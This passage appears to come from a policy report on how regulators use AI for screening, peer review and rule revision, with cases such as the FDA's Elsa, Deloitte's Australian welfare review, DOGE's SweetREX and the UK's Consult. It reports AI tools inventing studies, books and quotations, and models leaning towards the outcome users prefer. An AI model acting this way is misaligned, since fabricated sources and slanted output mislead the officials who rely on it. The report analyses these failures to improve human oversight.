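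FDA commissioner Marty Makary answered that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that staff could choose whether to use Elsa. He conceded that it could "potentially hallucinate", as other language models can. Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* adds that an FDA spokesman accused CNN of mischaracterising information from the agency. Makary said most staff used Elsa for organising work, such as finding studies and summarising meetings, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*. Those tasks are lower-risk than approving a drug, but an invented study can still mislead staff who use Elsa to find research.

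Six anonymous accounts can't establish how often Elsa was wrong, and *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) also includes accounts from employees who found it accurate and helpful. The complaints date from Elsa's first two months, so they are weak evidence about the current version. The point about double-checking is less dated, because a reviewer who doubts a citation still needs time to search for the study and discover that it doesn't exist.

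### What a summary leaves out

A supervisor can look up an invented study in a summary, but an important omission is harder to catch because it leaves nothing in the text to check.

A 200-page auditor's report on a payment firm might mention on page 143 that the firm twice used customers' money to pay wages and returned it within two days. The model's summary might read: "The firm holds customers' money in separate accounts, and the auditor considers the controls adequate." Both statements are in the report. If the summary links each one to its page, the supervisor can confirm them in five minutes and will feel more confident. That confidence is justified for those two statements, but she still has no reason to turn to page 143 and read about the wages.

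Links from a summary to the source report are a good way to catch invented claims, but they are almost no help in finding omissions. Somebody has to read the whole report to be sure that the summary has left out nothing important, so the summary saves no time.

Some source documents are themselves summaries. One authority in Prenio's survey was developing a tool that analyses the minutes of bank board meetings to assess how far each director dominated the discussion and how much opinions differed. If the company secretary left a director's objection out of the minutes, the tool may underestimate how much the board disagreed.

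Omissions in summaries can also cause examiners to miss problems that the screening software caught. Suppose the six examiners spend half an hour on each summary instead of reading the 585 flagged reports in full. This saves about 1,900 hours a year, more than one examiner's working time. If the summaries leave out the decisive passage in 10% of the problem reports, the examiners will close nine of the 90 reports that the software had correctly flagged. Missed cases will rise from ten to 19, and the sensitivity of the whole process will fall from 90% to 81%, even though the software works as well as before.

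Measuring how often summaries omit something serious takes fairly little work. An examiner reads the original report and writes down the points she thinks matter, then opens the summary to see which are missing. The order matters because reading a clean summary first can make her less suspicious of the original. If summaries omit something serious in 5% of reports, checking 60 reports gives a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. That takes 30 days of work, compared with 1,220 days for the same chance of finding a missed case among the unflagged reports. Summaries of unflagged reports also need checking, since a model may omit more from a report it classifies as routine.

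A regulator can also replace the free summary with fixed questions, such as "Did the firm use customers' money for any other purpose?", and require the model to answer each with a passage from the report or "not found". If the model misses something, it then gives a definite answer that an examiner can check. Prenio describes a similar tool, still under development, that checks whether banks' recovery plans contain each required element. It gives its reasons and marks what needs a closer look, and supervisors make the final evaluation. This approach is limited by the questions people think to ask. A list that covered only account names and balances would miss the note on page 143.

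### Where to spend the examiners' time

The simplest way to find more problems of a familiar kind is to lower the threshold. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reports flagged | Missed cases | Days to read the flagged reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 99% | 169 | 30 | 85 |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 585 | 10 | 293 |
| Low | 97% | 85% | 1,582 | 3 | 791 |

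Lowering the threshold from high to middle requires 21 extra readings for each extra problem found, and lowering it from middle to low requires 142. Reading unflagged reports at random takes far more, about 940 readings per problem.

A report of a new kind of problem can score near zero, below any threshold that flags few enough reports for examiners to read. A random sample is as likely to include that report as any other. It also lets the regulator estimate how many cases the system misses without relying on the system's scores. Examiners should read the sampled reports in full, because a summary from the same system could leave out what its score had missed.

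Examiners can also check many reports for a single fault and switch to a different fault every few months. If each check takes 20 minutes, one person can check 500 reports in about 23 days, whereas reading them in full would take 250 days. The check finds only the chosen fault, so the choice matters. Choosing faults from past enforcement cases would mostly repeat what the system already does. Conversations with firms' staff or recent rule changes would be better sources. Switching faults also makes it harder for firms to learn which parts of a report nobody reads.

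Outside complaints can be the most efficient way to find missed cases. Suppose the regulator has received unusual complaints about 300 of the firms with unflagged reports, and five of the ten missed cases are among them. Examiners would read 60 reports for each problem found, less than half as many as they would if the regulator lowered the threshold from middle to low. The regulator can't use the result to estimate its total missed cases, though, because the 300 firms aren't a random sample.

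Examiners may also see complaints only after AI has processed them. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, uses AI to summarise "thousands and thousands of complaints", its chief information officer says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. The new Korean system takes complaints into account when it selects cases, so they are no longer a fully independent check on it. Chakraborty and Bhatia also mention the risk that bots on social media could feed malicious material to SEBI's models. Fake complaints could similarly mislead a regulator that uses software to count complaints.

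The example regulator would have time for most of this. Reading the 585 flagged reports, the 300 with unusual complaints and 500 chosen at random would use 1,385 of its examiners' 2,640 half-day readings, and they can expect to find about 95 problems. That leaves six or seven days to investigate each problem. The random sample would be the obvious part to cut, since it takes more than one examiner's whole year and will probably find one problem or none. A regulator that cuts it should stop quoting a figure for the system's sensitivity, because it will have no current evidence for one.

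## Reviewing findings and comparing performance

Unlike screening, review compares findings from many reports to see why some bodies did better than others, whether their explanations are sound, and what the rest should change. In Sabel and Zeitlin's design, the people whose work is under review also do the reviewing, and the process should change some of their minds.

Suppose that nine of the forty benefit offices telephone claimants before refusing their claims, and that these nine lose half as many appeals as the others. An AI system that reads all forty reports could easily notice this, while forty managers who have each read three other reports probably wouldn't. AI improves this kind of comparison, as long as the reports mention the phone calls.

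Somebody then has to find out why the nine offices lose fewer appeals. The calls may prevent mistakes, or the callers may be talking people out of appealing. A good AI system would generate both explanations and ask the offices about them, but it would receive a written answer, possibly from another AI system. A manager who has made such calls knows to ask what the caller says when a claimant gets angry, and she has a fair chance of noticing when a colleague is making up the answer.

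The other 31 managers also have to be persuaded, since they would need to find staff time for the calls. AI can change people's minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards those it suggested. But a manager persuaded this way may not know what convinced her, and she will struggle to defend the calls when someone wants to cut them.

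A regulator that lets AI write the review will probably have a person check it, so a lot depends on how well people check.

### How well people check AI output

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on two kinds of error that people can make when checking a machine's advice. Errors of commission occur when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission occur when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

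The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe how it worked:

1. In Italy and Germany, 528 members of the public played job and loan applicants. For the job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the loan, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.
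2. The researchers trained simple prediction models on the results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. A "fair" model left both out.
3. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants, twelve times over. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair model's advice and a third had the generic model's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

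The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. Even so, the professionals followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Neither model was followed very closely. When a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model's advice.

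Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. Advice from the fair model removed this preference, and advice from the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. The fair model did not reduce the bias against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet people who mostly ignored a biased system still passed on some of its bias, so a regulator can't assume that a supervisor who often disagrees with her AI is correcting it.

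Thirteen of the professionals also gave interviews. They said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether past decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should monitor outcomes continuously instead of relying on individuals to catch bias.

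The models in this experiment gave grades and simple weights for each characteristic. A language model writes arguments, which could be more persuasive than such weights or easier to find fault with.

Other experiments found people more willing to follow AI advice. Researchers at the University of Washington asked participants to pick three of five job candidates for interview, first alone and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants' choices mirrored the AI's bias. However, the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants lost nothing by following the advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily AI can sway a close decision than of whether people would catch an obvious mistake.

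*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured mistakes more directly, in an experiment on West Point cadets and members of the public. Participants made an identification, then saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong suggestion in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Those rates are fairly low, but they cover only errors of commission.

Whether people correct an AI's mistakes seems to depend heavily on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen that requires one click to agree but a written justification to disagree therefore discourages the corrections that the regulator wants.

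There is also good news about experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine, five used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to hurry, and the few that tested experts on their own kind of task found much weaker bias. (The survey's subtotals add up to ten, so the counts are approximate.)

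An experienced examiner who has two and a half hours for a familiar kind of file resembles the experts in those studies. If she has only seven minutes per file, she has much the same reason to hurry as the online workers.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations sometimes make people rely on AI too much, but that they help when checking an answer is easier than working it out from scratch. For the benefit offices, a reviewer can easily check "these nine offices phone claimants first; see page 12 of each report", but "Northgate has a strong culture of fairness" is hard to check however well the system explains it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging the output of an AI that is right most of the time, and likewise found that helping them effectively is difficult.

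### What academic peer review adds

Academic peer review involves people reviewing long written work as part of their job, which none of these experiments did. Researchers have measured it better than any regulator has measured its own reviews. Before a conference or journal publishes a paper, other researchers read it, comment on it and score it, and the authors can usually reply. Large conferences handle thousands of papers in the same format, so researchers can run proper experiments.

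Peer review between public bodies is only partly like peer review at a conference. A conference has to accept or reject each paper, and its reviewers are usually anonymous and have no further dealings with the authors. Benefit managers who review one another are looking for methods to copy, and they will meet again the next year. An office with bad results also has to keep serving its claimants, whereas a rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere.

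Human peer review is also a modest standard to beat. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) cites a 2014 experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. At another conference in 2023, authors flagged 12.9% of the reviews they received as poor.

Thakkar and colleagues ran an experiment at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference that received 11,603 papers. They randomly selected about half of the reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed anything inaccurate or petty, and a fifth tidied the format. If the comments passed automated checks, the reviewer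 received them privately and could ignore them.

The system sent comments on 18,946 reviews, and reviewers revised 26.6% of them, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of reviews without knowing which version came first, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Those pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the typical improvement was smaller. Processing cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $3 per extra revision.

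The comments made reviews clearer but hardly affected scores or acceptance decisions. While authors were replying to their reviews, 31.7% of the reviewers who had received comments changed a score, compared with 30.6% of the others. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers in the feedback group and 30.8% for the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The designers hadn't meant the system to supply new ideas. It also rarely flagged a reviewer's misunderstanding of a paper, because it had to be certain and quote the relevant passage to do so.

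Some reviewers go further and let AI draft the review. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 used language models in drafting. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites another analysis of ICLR reviews, which estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. Both figures are old by the standards of AI, and the share today could be much higher. They also combine assistance and delegation, since a reviewer who read the paper closely and had a model correct her English counts the same as one who had a model write the review without reading the paper.

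AI can be quite good at finding points to raise in a review. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* describes a test in which GPT-4 commented on full papers. Its comments overlapped with a human reviewer's by 30.9% for Nature journals and 39.2% for ICLR, about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped. In a study of 308 researchers, 57.4% found such feedback helpful. The paper also warns of inflated ratings, which fits the evidence that models prefer output similar to their own.

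A regulator could probably replace one of several human reviewers with a model and still get a similar list of criticisms, but it would have one fewer person who had read the work and might learn from it.

### An assurance review with invented sources

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework automates penalties for people on welfare. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check independently whether the framework followed the law and the department's own policy. Deloitte's final report, delivered on 4 July 2025, cited books that don't exist.

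The Department of Finance has released a letter in which Deloitte lists the tasks it gave to AI. The largest was analysing the system's computer code. The employment department had assessed and agreed to Deloitte's proposal, which covered the tools and their risks. Near the end, Deloitte's team also used AI for two smaller jobs, which it called "publishing related tasks". The team asked AI to shorten a prepared summary of a court case, and to complete draft footnotes in the right style using a source list the team supplied.

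The known errors were in the two smaller jobs. Even when completing a footnote, a model that lacks a title or page number may make up a plausible one.

At least two checks failed to catch all the errors in Deloitte's report. The firm's staff had been trained to compare AI output with the source material, and Deloitte says their review corrected some errors but missed others. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations then checked the report itself. Emails it released include a list of twelve problems that an official sent to Deloitte three days before delivery. Nine were broken web links and three concerned page numbers. The invented books had no links, so checking for broken links could not expose them.

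Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. He read that Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public law at the same university, had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. "It sounded preposterous," he said, according to Fortune (2025). Ara reports that he knocked on colleagues' doors to ask about the titles and then emailed the Australian Financial Review. Newsday reports that he found up to 20 errors.

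Software could have caught the missing books by searching a library catalogue. Some of the other problems took more knowledge to detect. The newspaper also reported that Deloitte had cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a recommendation that the article argued against. Deloitte called that reading misguided. Settling the disagreement requires somebody to read Carney's article and understand the welfare system.

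Deloitte's report had cited one invented book in six footnotes, with page numbers. In its first corrections, Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations with the same real book chapter, without page numbers. If the six passages had depended on a source's content, changing the source should have led someone to reconsider them. Deloitte told the department that the errors did not affect the substance of the report.

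Five days later, the journalist found a quotation that was attributed to a federal judge but didn't appear in the court's orders. It was cited to paragraphs 25 and 26, which the orders didn't have. Deloitte's staff had put the summary of that case through an AI tool, though the error could already have been in the draft they gave it.

Later letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that Deloitte and its client also disagreed over disclosure. Deloitte had told the finance department that its client knew the cause of the errors. The client replied that nobody had told it AI was responsible, and demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. That was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the party's account of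 a Senate hearing. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records another corrected version in February 2026.

Deloitte and the department say the recommendations still stand. They may well be right, because much of the review was based on the code and on interviews. But a reader of the July report couldn't tell which claims had real evidence behind them.

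After the story broke, the department checked the references and marked each as accurate or in need of review. The final report had about 141 footnotes. Checking them all at ten minutes each takes about three working days, and it would have been well worth spending that time in June.

### Four ways to arrange a review

A regulator can keep people involved in an AI-assisted review in several ways. The table gives a rough estimate of the staff time each would take for the forty benefit offices, based on invented but plausible times and a working day of seven and a half hours.

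| Procedure | What people do | Cost for forty reports |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement first | A reviewer reads each report for half a day and spends half an hour recording her view and comparing it with the AI's | About 23 days |
| AI as critic | A reviewer spends half an hour responding to the AI's comments on her draft | About 3 days, plus $20 at the ICLR price; writing the drafts is extra |
| Live questioning | Managers meet in groups of four, after six hours' reading each, and spend 45 minutes on each report | 48 days, spread over forty managers |
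| Named author for each finding | One person spends an hour checking the evidence for each of 200 findings and answers for them | About 27 days |

One method *Trusting the Tool* lists for reducing over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Some participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* still switched to wrong advice after answering first, but the record of their first answers made those switches visible. Suppose a reviewer makes 200 judgements, disagrees with the AI on 30 and changes her mind on 24 of those. If a later check finds that she was originally right on 12 of the 30, at least six of her changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Without the record of her first answers, the regulator would see only that she agreed with the AI on 194 of 200 judgements, and might take that as a good result.

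A reviewer who judges a report before seeing the AI's assessment is less likely to repeat the AI's errors. But a tired reviewer can write "looks fine" for every report, so she should have to name the strongest and weakest part of each one, with a page number.

Using AI as a critic has the best evidence, because Thakkar and colleagues tested it in a randomised experiment on real reviewers. It is also very cheap. But it only works if a person has written a draft, and the evidence is mostly about clarity. It might also turn a careless reviewer's vague draft into specific, polite comments, so that the regulator can no longer tell that she barely read the report. Keeping the first draft on file would solve that.

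Live questioning is the most expensive procedure and has the weakest direct evidence. At ICLR, almost a third of reviewers in each group changed a score while authors were replying. This suggests that an exchange with the people under review can change reviewers' minds, but the exchange was in writing, and no papers were randomly assigned to go without one. The argument for questioning managers live is that they can't leave the answers to their office's AI system.

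Naming an author for each finding relies on accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which is encouraging but vague. Deloitte was clearly accountable for its report as a firm, and that didn't prevent the errors. A name on each finding would have made one person responsible for checking the citation to Crawford's book. But people defend what they have signed, so a regulator that wants reviewers to correct their mistakes has to treat withdrawing a finding as ordinary work.

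The inspectorate wouldn't have enough staff time to do all of this for every office. With about 26 days of staff time, it could have a reviewer judge half the offices first each year, run the AI critic on those drafts, hold two live sessions, and name an author for the thirty findings most likely to change what offices do. Each session should include managers whose offices phone claimants and managers whose offices don't, because those who would have to find the staff time for calls have the best reason to ask whether they work.

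## Revising goals and rules

If the managers in those live sessions conclude that phoning claimants works, the inspectorate has to decide how to respond, because an oversight cycle that never changes its goals or rules only collects information. It could add phone calls to its measures, make them compulsory, or replace the appeals figure that made Northgate look good.

Revising a goal or rule involves five jobs: choosing what to reopen, reading what people say about it, drafting new text, deciding whether to adopt that text, and giving reasons that others can challenge. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, similarly distinguishes between using AI to find rules that need revision, help set their content, draft their preambles (the explanations published with them), and answer public comments. A regulator can truthfully say that people make the decision even if software does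 the other four jobs.

American federal agencies have made the best-documented attempts to hand several of these jobs to AI at once. The British government has better measurements, but only for reading responses.

### SweetREX and the housing department

In the summer of 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, pitched SweetREX, an "AI solution for regulation extermination", to staff at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*, the tool runs mainly on Google's Gemini model and is named after its creator, a third-year economics undergraduate. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, obtained the slides and instructions through freedom of information requests.

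The released papers, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describe this procedure:

1. For each section of a regulation, the program fetches the statutes that give the department authority for it.
2. The model compares the section with those statutes and with nine criteria. It enters YES or NO under "Statutorily Required" and marks clauses that staff could delete from sections they keep.
3. The results go into a spreadsheet with one row per section. Staff answer AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE, the last of which takes the section out of the process.
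4. The program turns the spreadsheet into a marked-up regulation and draft legal notices, including the preamble. Attorneys edit them.
5. After the public has commented, the program groups the comments by argument. Staff select the arguments they want in the final rule, and the program emails them a draft within minutes.

Staff can write only in the yellow cells, because the program ignores changes anywhere else. There they can reject a finding, suggest more deletions, restore a clause or make small wording changes that a deletion requires. They can ask for a substantive rewrite only "as a last resort", when deletion isn't feasible. A reviewer who thinks a rule has the right aim but the wrong method must wait to raise this until editing the draft notice. This suits experimentalist oversight poorly, because much of its purpose is to find better methods.

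The instructions also set a default: "We start with the position that the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case." Staff who disagree with the model must record their reasons, in three or four sentences on why a section is essential if they keep one the model would delete, or in one sentence if they delete one it would keep. A reviewer who accepts a deletion is finished with that row, while one who keeps the section then looks for clauses to remove.

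As in the data-labelling experiment, extra work is likely to discourage corrections, and in SweetREX it falls on the ones that save a rule.

The first question, whether a statute requires the section, is also narrower than it looks. Suppose Congress tells HUD to make sure subsidised homes are safe, and HUD responds by requiring a smoke alarm on every floor. The rule is lawful and does what Congress wanted, but NO could still be a literally correct answer because no statute mentions smoke alarms.

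Four of the nine criteria concern legal or constitutional authority, and two cover redundant rules and race-based classifications. The other three are policy judgements, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits. But the slide on the model's inputs lists only statutory text, which doesn't show a rule's benefits, such as how many fires smoke alarms have detected. DOGE promised to add economic analysis, with a fuller version "in a month or so". Without that analysis, the model would have to estimate the benefits from its training.

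### The case for a default of deletion

DOGE told HUD that SweetREX would automate the slowest steps and cut rulemaking time by at least 90%, and that program staff would keep control of every decision. DOGE's former top lawyer, James Burnham, called the creative use of AI a logical way to make progress in the limited time available, according to *Trampova administracija koristi alat umjetne inteligencije kako bi smanjila polovinu saveznih propisa*, in which Avaz relays a Washington Post report.

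The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has long urged them to review their old rules, but acknowledges that they often lack the resources. Software can compare a whole department's regulations with the statutes in a fortnight, which no team of lawyers could do. The demand for three or four sentences is also fairly modest, since a rule that nobody in the department can defend in a paragraph may well be unnecessary.

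Critics doubt the recommendations. A source familiar with the documents told FedScoop that language models tend to adopt the outcome their users prefer, so a model prompted to deregulate will find more rules to delete. A former Labor Department employee doubted that a model could make reasoned judgements based on *Loper Bright*, which underlies some of the criteria. In that 2024 decision, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. One HUD official, quoted by Avaz, said the tool had misread the law in several cases.

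Misreadings matter less if reviewers have time to catch them. PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory ‘Delete’ List*, also relaying the Washington Post, reports "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. Over ten working days, a single reviewer would have had about four minutes per section, while ten reviewers would have had about 40 minutes, enough to read a section alongside its statute.

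### A hundred thousand comments in twelve minutes

DOGE's estimates for reading public comments are hard to take seriously. DOGE estimates that people need roughly 36 hours to review more than 100,000 comments and that SweetREX would cut this to 2.4 hours, FedScoop reports. At 36 hours, a human reader would spend about 1.3 seconds on each comment.

The two figures probably cover every step of a rulemaking, since a drop from 36 hours to 2.4 matches the 93% saving claimed on the slide. For comments alone, the slide lists ten hours of legal work without AI, or 0.36 seconds per comment, and 0.2 hours with AI. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) likewise gives a time of under half an hour.

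The slide's heading refers to average hours per regulatory section, so the ten hours may apply to each section rather than to the whole rulemaking. For a rulemaking with 50 sections, that would make 500 hours, or 18 seconds per comment. Many comments in mass campaigns are also copies of the same letter. But the former Labor Department employee called the baseline "wildly incorrect" and said that review often took weeks, even for rules the department was hurrying.

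This mistake makes SweetREX look less impressive than it should, since a tool that replaced weeks of work would save far more than ten hours. The 0.2 hours is a bigger worry because it leaves the lawyers twelve minutes to check the program's account of 100,000 comments.

### Did it change any rules?

No public evidence links SweetREX to a change in any particular HUD rule. A source told FedScoop that neither the released papers nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, would settle the question. HUD didn't answer when asked whether it had deployed the tool.

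SweetREX is missing from HUD's inventory of AI uses, but so was another tool that HUD was about to launch in September 2026, according to *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (Bracken, 2026). Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that HUD has also withheld more than 100 documents on DOGE's use of AI to pick regulations, on the ground that prompts to an AI system are privileged deliberation. Harper warns that the same argument could hide nearly any policy that involved an algorithm.

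Claims about other agencies are stronger. According to the Washington Post report, the tool wrote "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, though PYMNTS names no rule. The Department of Veterans Affairs has released records confirming that it used AI to repeal guidance documents, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. Guidance generally doesn't bind the public as a regulation does.

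SweetREX may have led to rule changes, or HUD may have watched the presentation and continued as before. An agency could prevent this uncertainty by stating in each published notice whether AI proposed the change and who reviewed it.

### A draft rule in twenty minutes

The US Department of Transportation planned to use AI mainly for drafting. ProPublica reported on the plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

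That text is the rule, and the rest of a notice explains and justifies it. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of this supporting material as "word salad". If the 80% to 90% figure refers to the volume of writing, it could be accurate and staff would still have to make nearly all the difficult decisions.

Officials mainly wanted to write rules faster, because a complicated regulation can take years. General counsel Gregory Zerzan said getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone."

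Staff objected that the work requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 attorneys. These losses give it a stronger reason to use AI but leave fewer people to catch errors.

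The 30-day target allows less checking than it seems to. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages. At ten minutes a page, carefully checking a 300-page draft takes 50 hours, which is 150 times as long as Gemini takes to write it. One rule writer could check about three drafts a month if she did nothing else. A department that used Gemini to produce rules in large numbers would soon have more drafts than its staff could check. This is the same approval problem as in the FCA example.

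By the time of the report, the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to an employee briefed on the matter. In April 2026, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* still described the wider plan as something the department was "reportedly" considering. It is unclear how far the department has since gone beyond that draft. Two administration technology officials doubted its claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

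*Some First Principles* mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

### Consult, a tool with published tests

The British government's Consult does the much smaller job of sorting responses to public consultations, of which the government runs about 500 a year. The model first proposes a list of themes for each question. The policy team edits and approves the list. The model then matches each response to one or more themes, but officials still write the policy.

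The Independent Water Commission's review of the water sector received more than 50,000 responses. Think Digital Partners (2025) reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its output. Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams doing the same task agreed with each other 55% of the time.

Another government measure shows a smaller advantage. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the tool's labels that reviewers also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found:

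F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If reviewers attach 100 theme labels to a set of responses and the tool attaches 95, of which 74 match, precision is 78%, recall is 74% and F1 is 0.76. According to *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 on the water responses, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers. By that measure, Consult is slightly better than another human reviewer, which is a good result for £240.

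In an earlier evaluation, French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) tested Consult on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Consult scored 0.76 and ranked the themes in almost the same order as expert reviewers did. The reviewers left its labels unchanged for 60% of responses, but they may have changed too few, since starting from the tool's labels exposed them to automation bias.

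Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per comment, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*. At that speed, checking 100,000 comments would take about 640 hours, and a reviewer could check about 31 in SweetREX's twelve minutes.

Consult's users didn't check everything either. Their 22 hours come to 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, hardly more than in DOGE's estimate. At 23 seconds each, the experts would have had time for about 3,400 responses, or 7%. Checking a sample is sensible when the tool only sorts and somebody has compared its labels with labels assigned by people, but DOGE's slides include no such comparison.

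### The point that only three people make

Agreement on themes shows that a tool fairly represents what most people said, but it is weak evidence that the tool catches rare or new points, which may be the most useful part of a consultation.

Suppose reviewers attach 3,000 labels to the 2,000 Scottish responses, and three of the responses are from nurses who report that a numbing cream popular with clinics reacts badly with a common medicine. Nobody in the government knew about this reaction. If Consult puts all three responses under "general safety concerns" and misses the more specific label that a reviewer would have added, its recall falls by a tenth of a percentage point. The F1 score stays at 0.76 and the ranking of themes doesn't change.

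The warning could also be lost earlier, when the model lists the themes. A point made by three people in 2,000 may not become a theme, and the policy team would have to read the responses to notice that it was missing. Even if every later label is correct, nobody might learn about the cream.

Human analysts also miss such points, especially after reading hundreds of responses in a week. To compare analysts with the tool fairly, two people could each read the same 300 responses in full and list each distinct point once, however many people made it. The team would then check how many of those points appear in the tool's output and how many in a third analyst's work. At five minutes a response, the two full readings would take 50 hours.

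In ordinary use, a person should read every response that the tool can't place confidently, along with a random sample of the rest. For the cosmetic consultation, reading every response from nurses and doctors would also make sense. These checks might still have missed the warning, because the tool may have confidently placed the nurses' responses under general safety and the sample may not have included them.

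### What American law requires of an agency

The three approaches hand over different parts of revision. As in the FCA inventory, "inferred" marks answers that the descriptions don't state.

| Job | SweetREX | DOT plan | Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to reopen | AI proposes, and deletion stands unless staff object | People (inferred) | People |
| Reading responses | AI groups comments, and staff select arguments | Not described | AI sorts by theme, and experts check some |
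| Drafting | AI, then attorneys edit | AI for 80–90%, then staff proofread | People |
| Deciding | Program staff and attorneys | Officials (inferred) | People |
| Giving reasons | AI drafts, using staff's explanations where they disagreed | AI drafts | People |

The last row causes the most legal difficulty in the United States. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to make, change or repeal a rule must generally publish its proposal, invite comments, consider them, answer the significant points, and explain the final rule. Comments aren't votes, and one letter that exposes a serious flaw can matter more than 50,000 copies of a slogan, so an agency can't meet this duty by ranking themes by popularity.

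A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious". *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) lists the main grounds, which are that the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. If three commenters had warned HUD about a danger and the program had obscured the warning by putting it in a large group of comments, a court could strike down the rule on the second ground even if no official had seen the warning.

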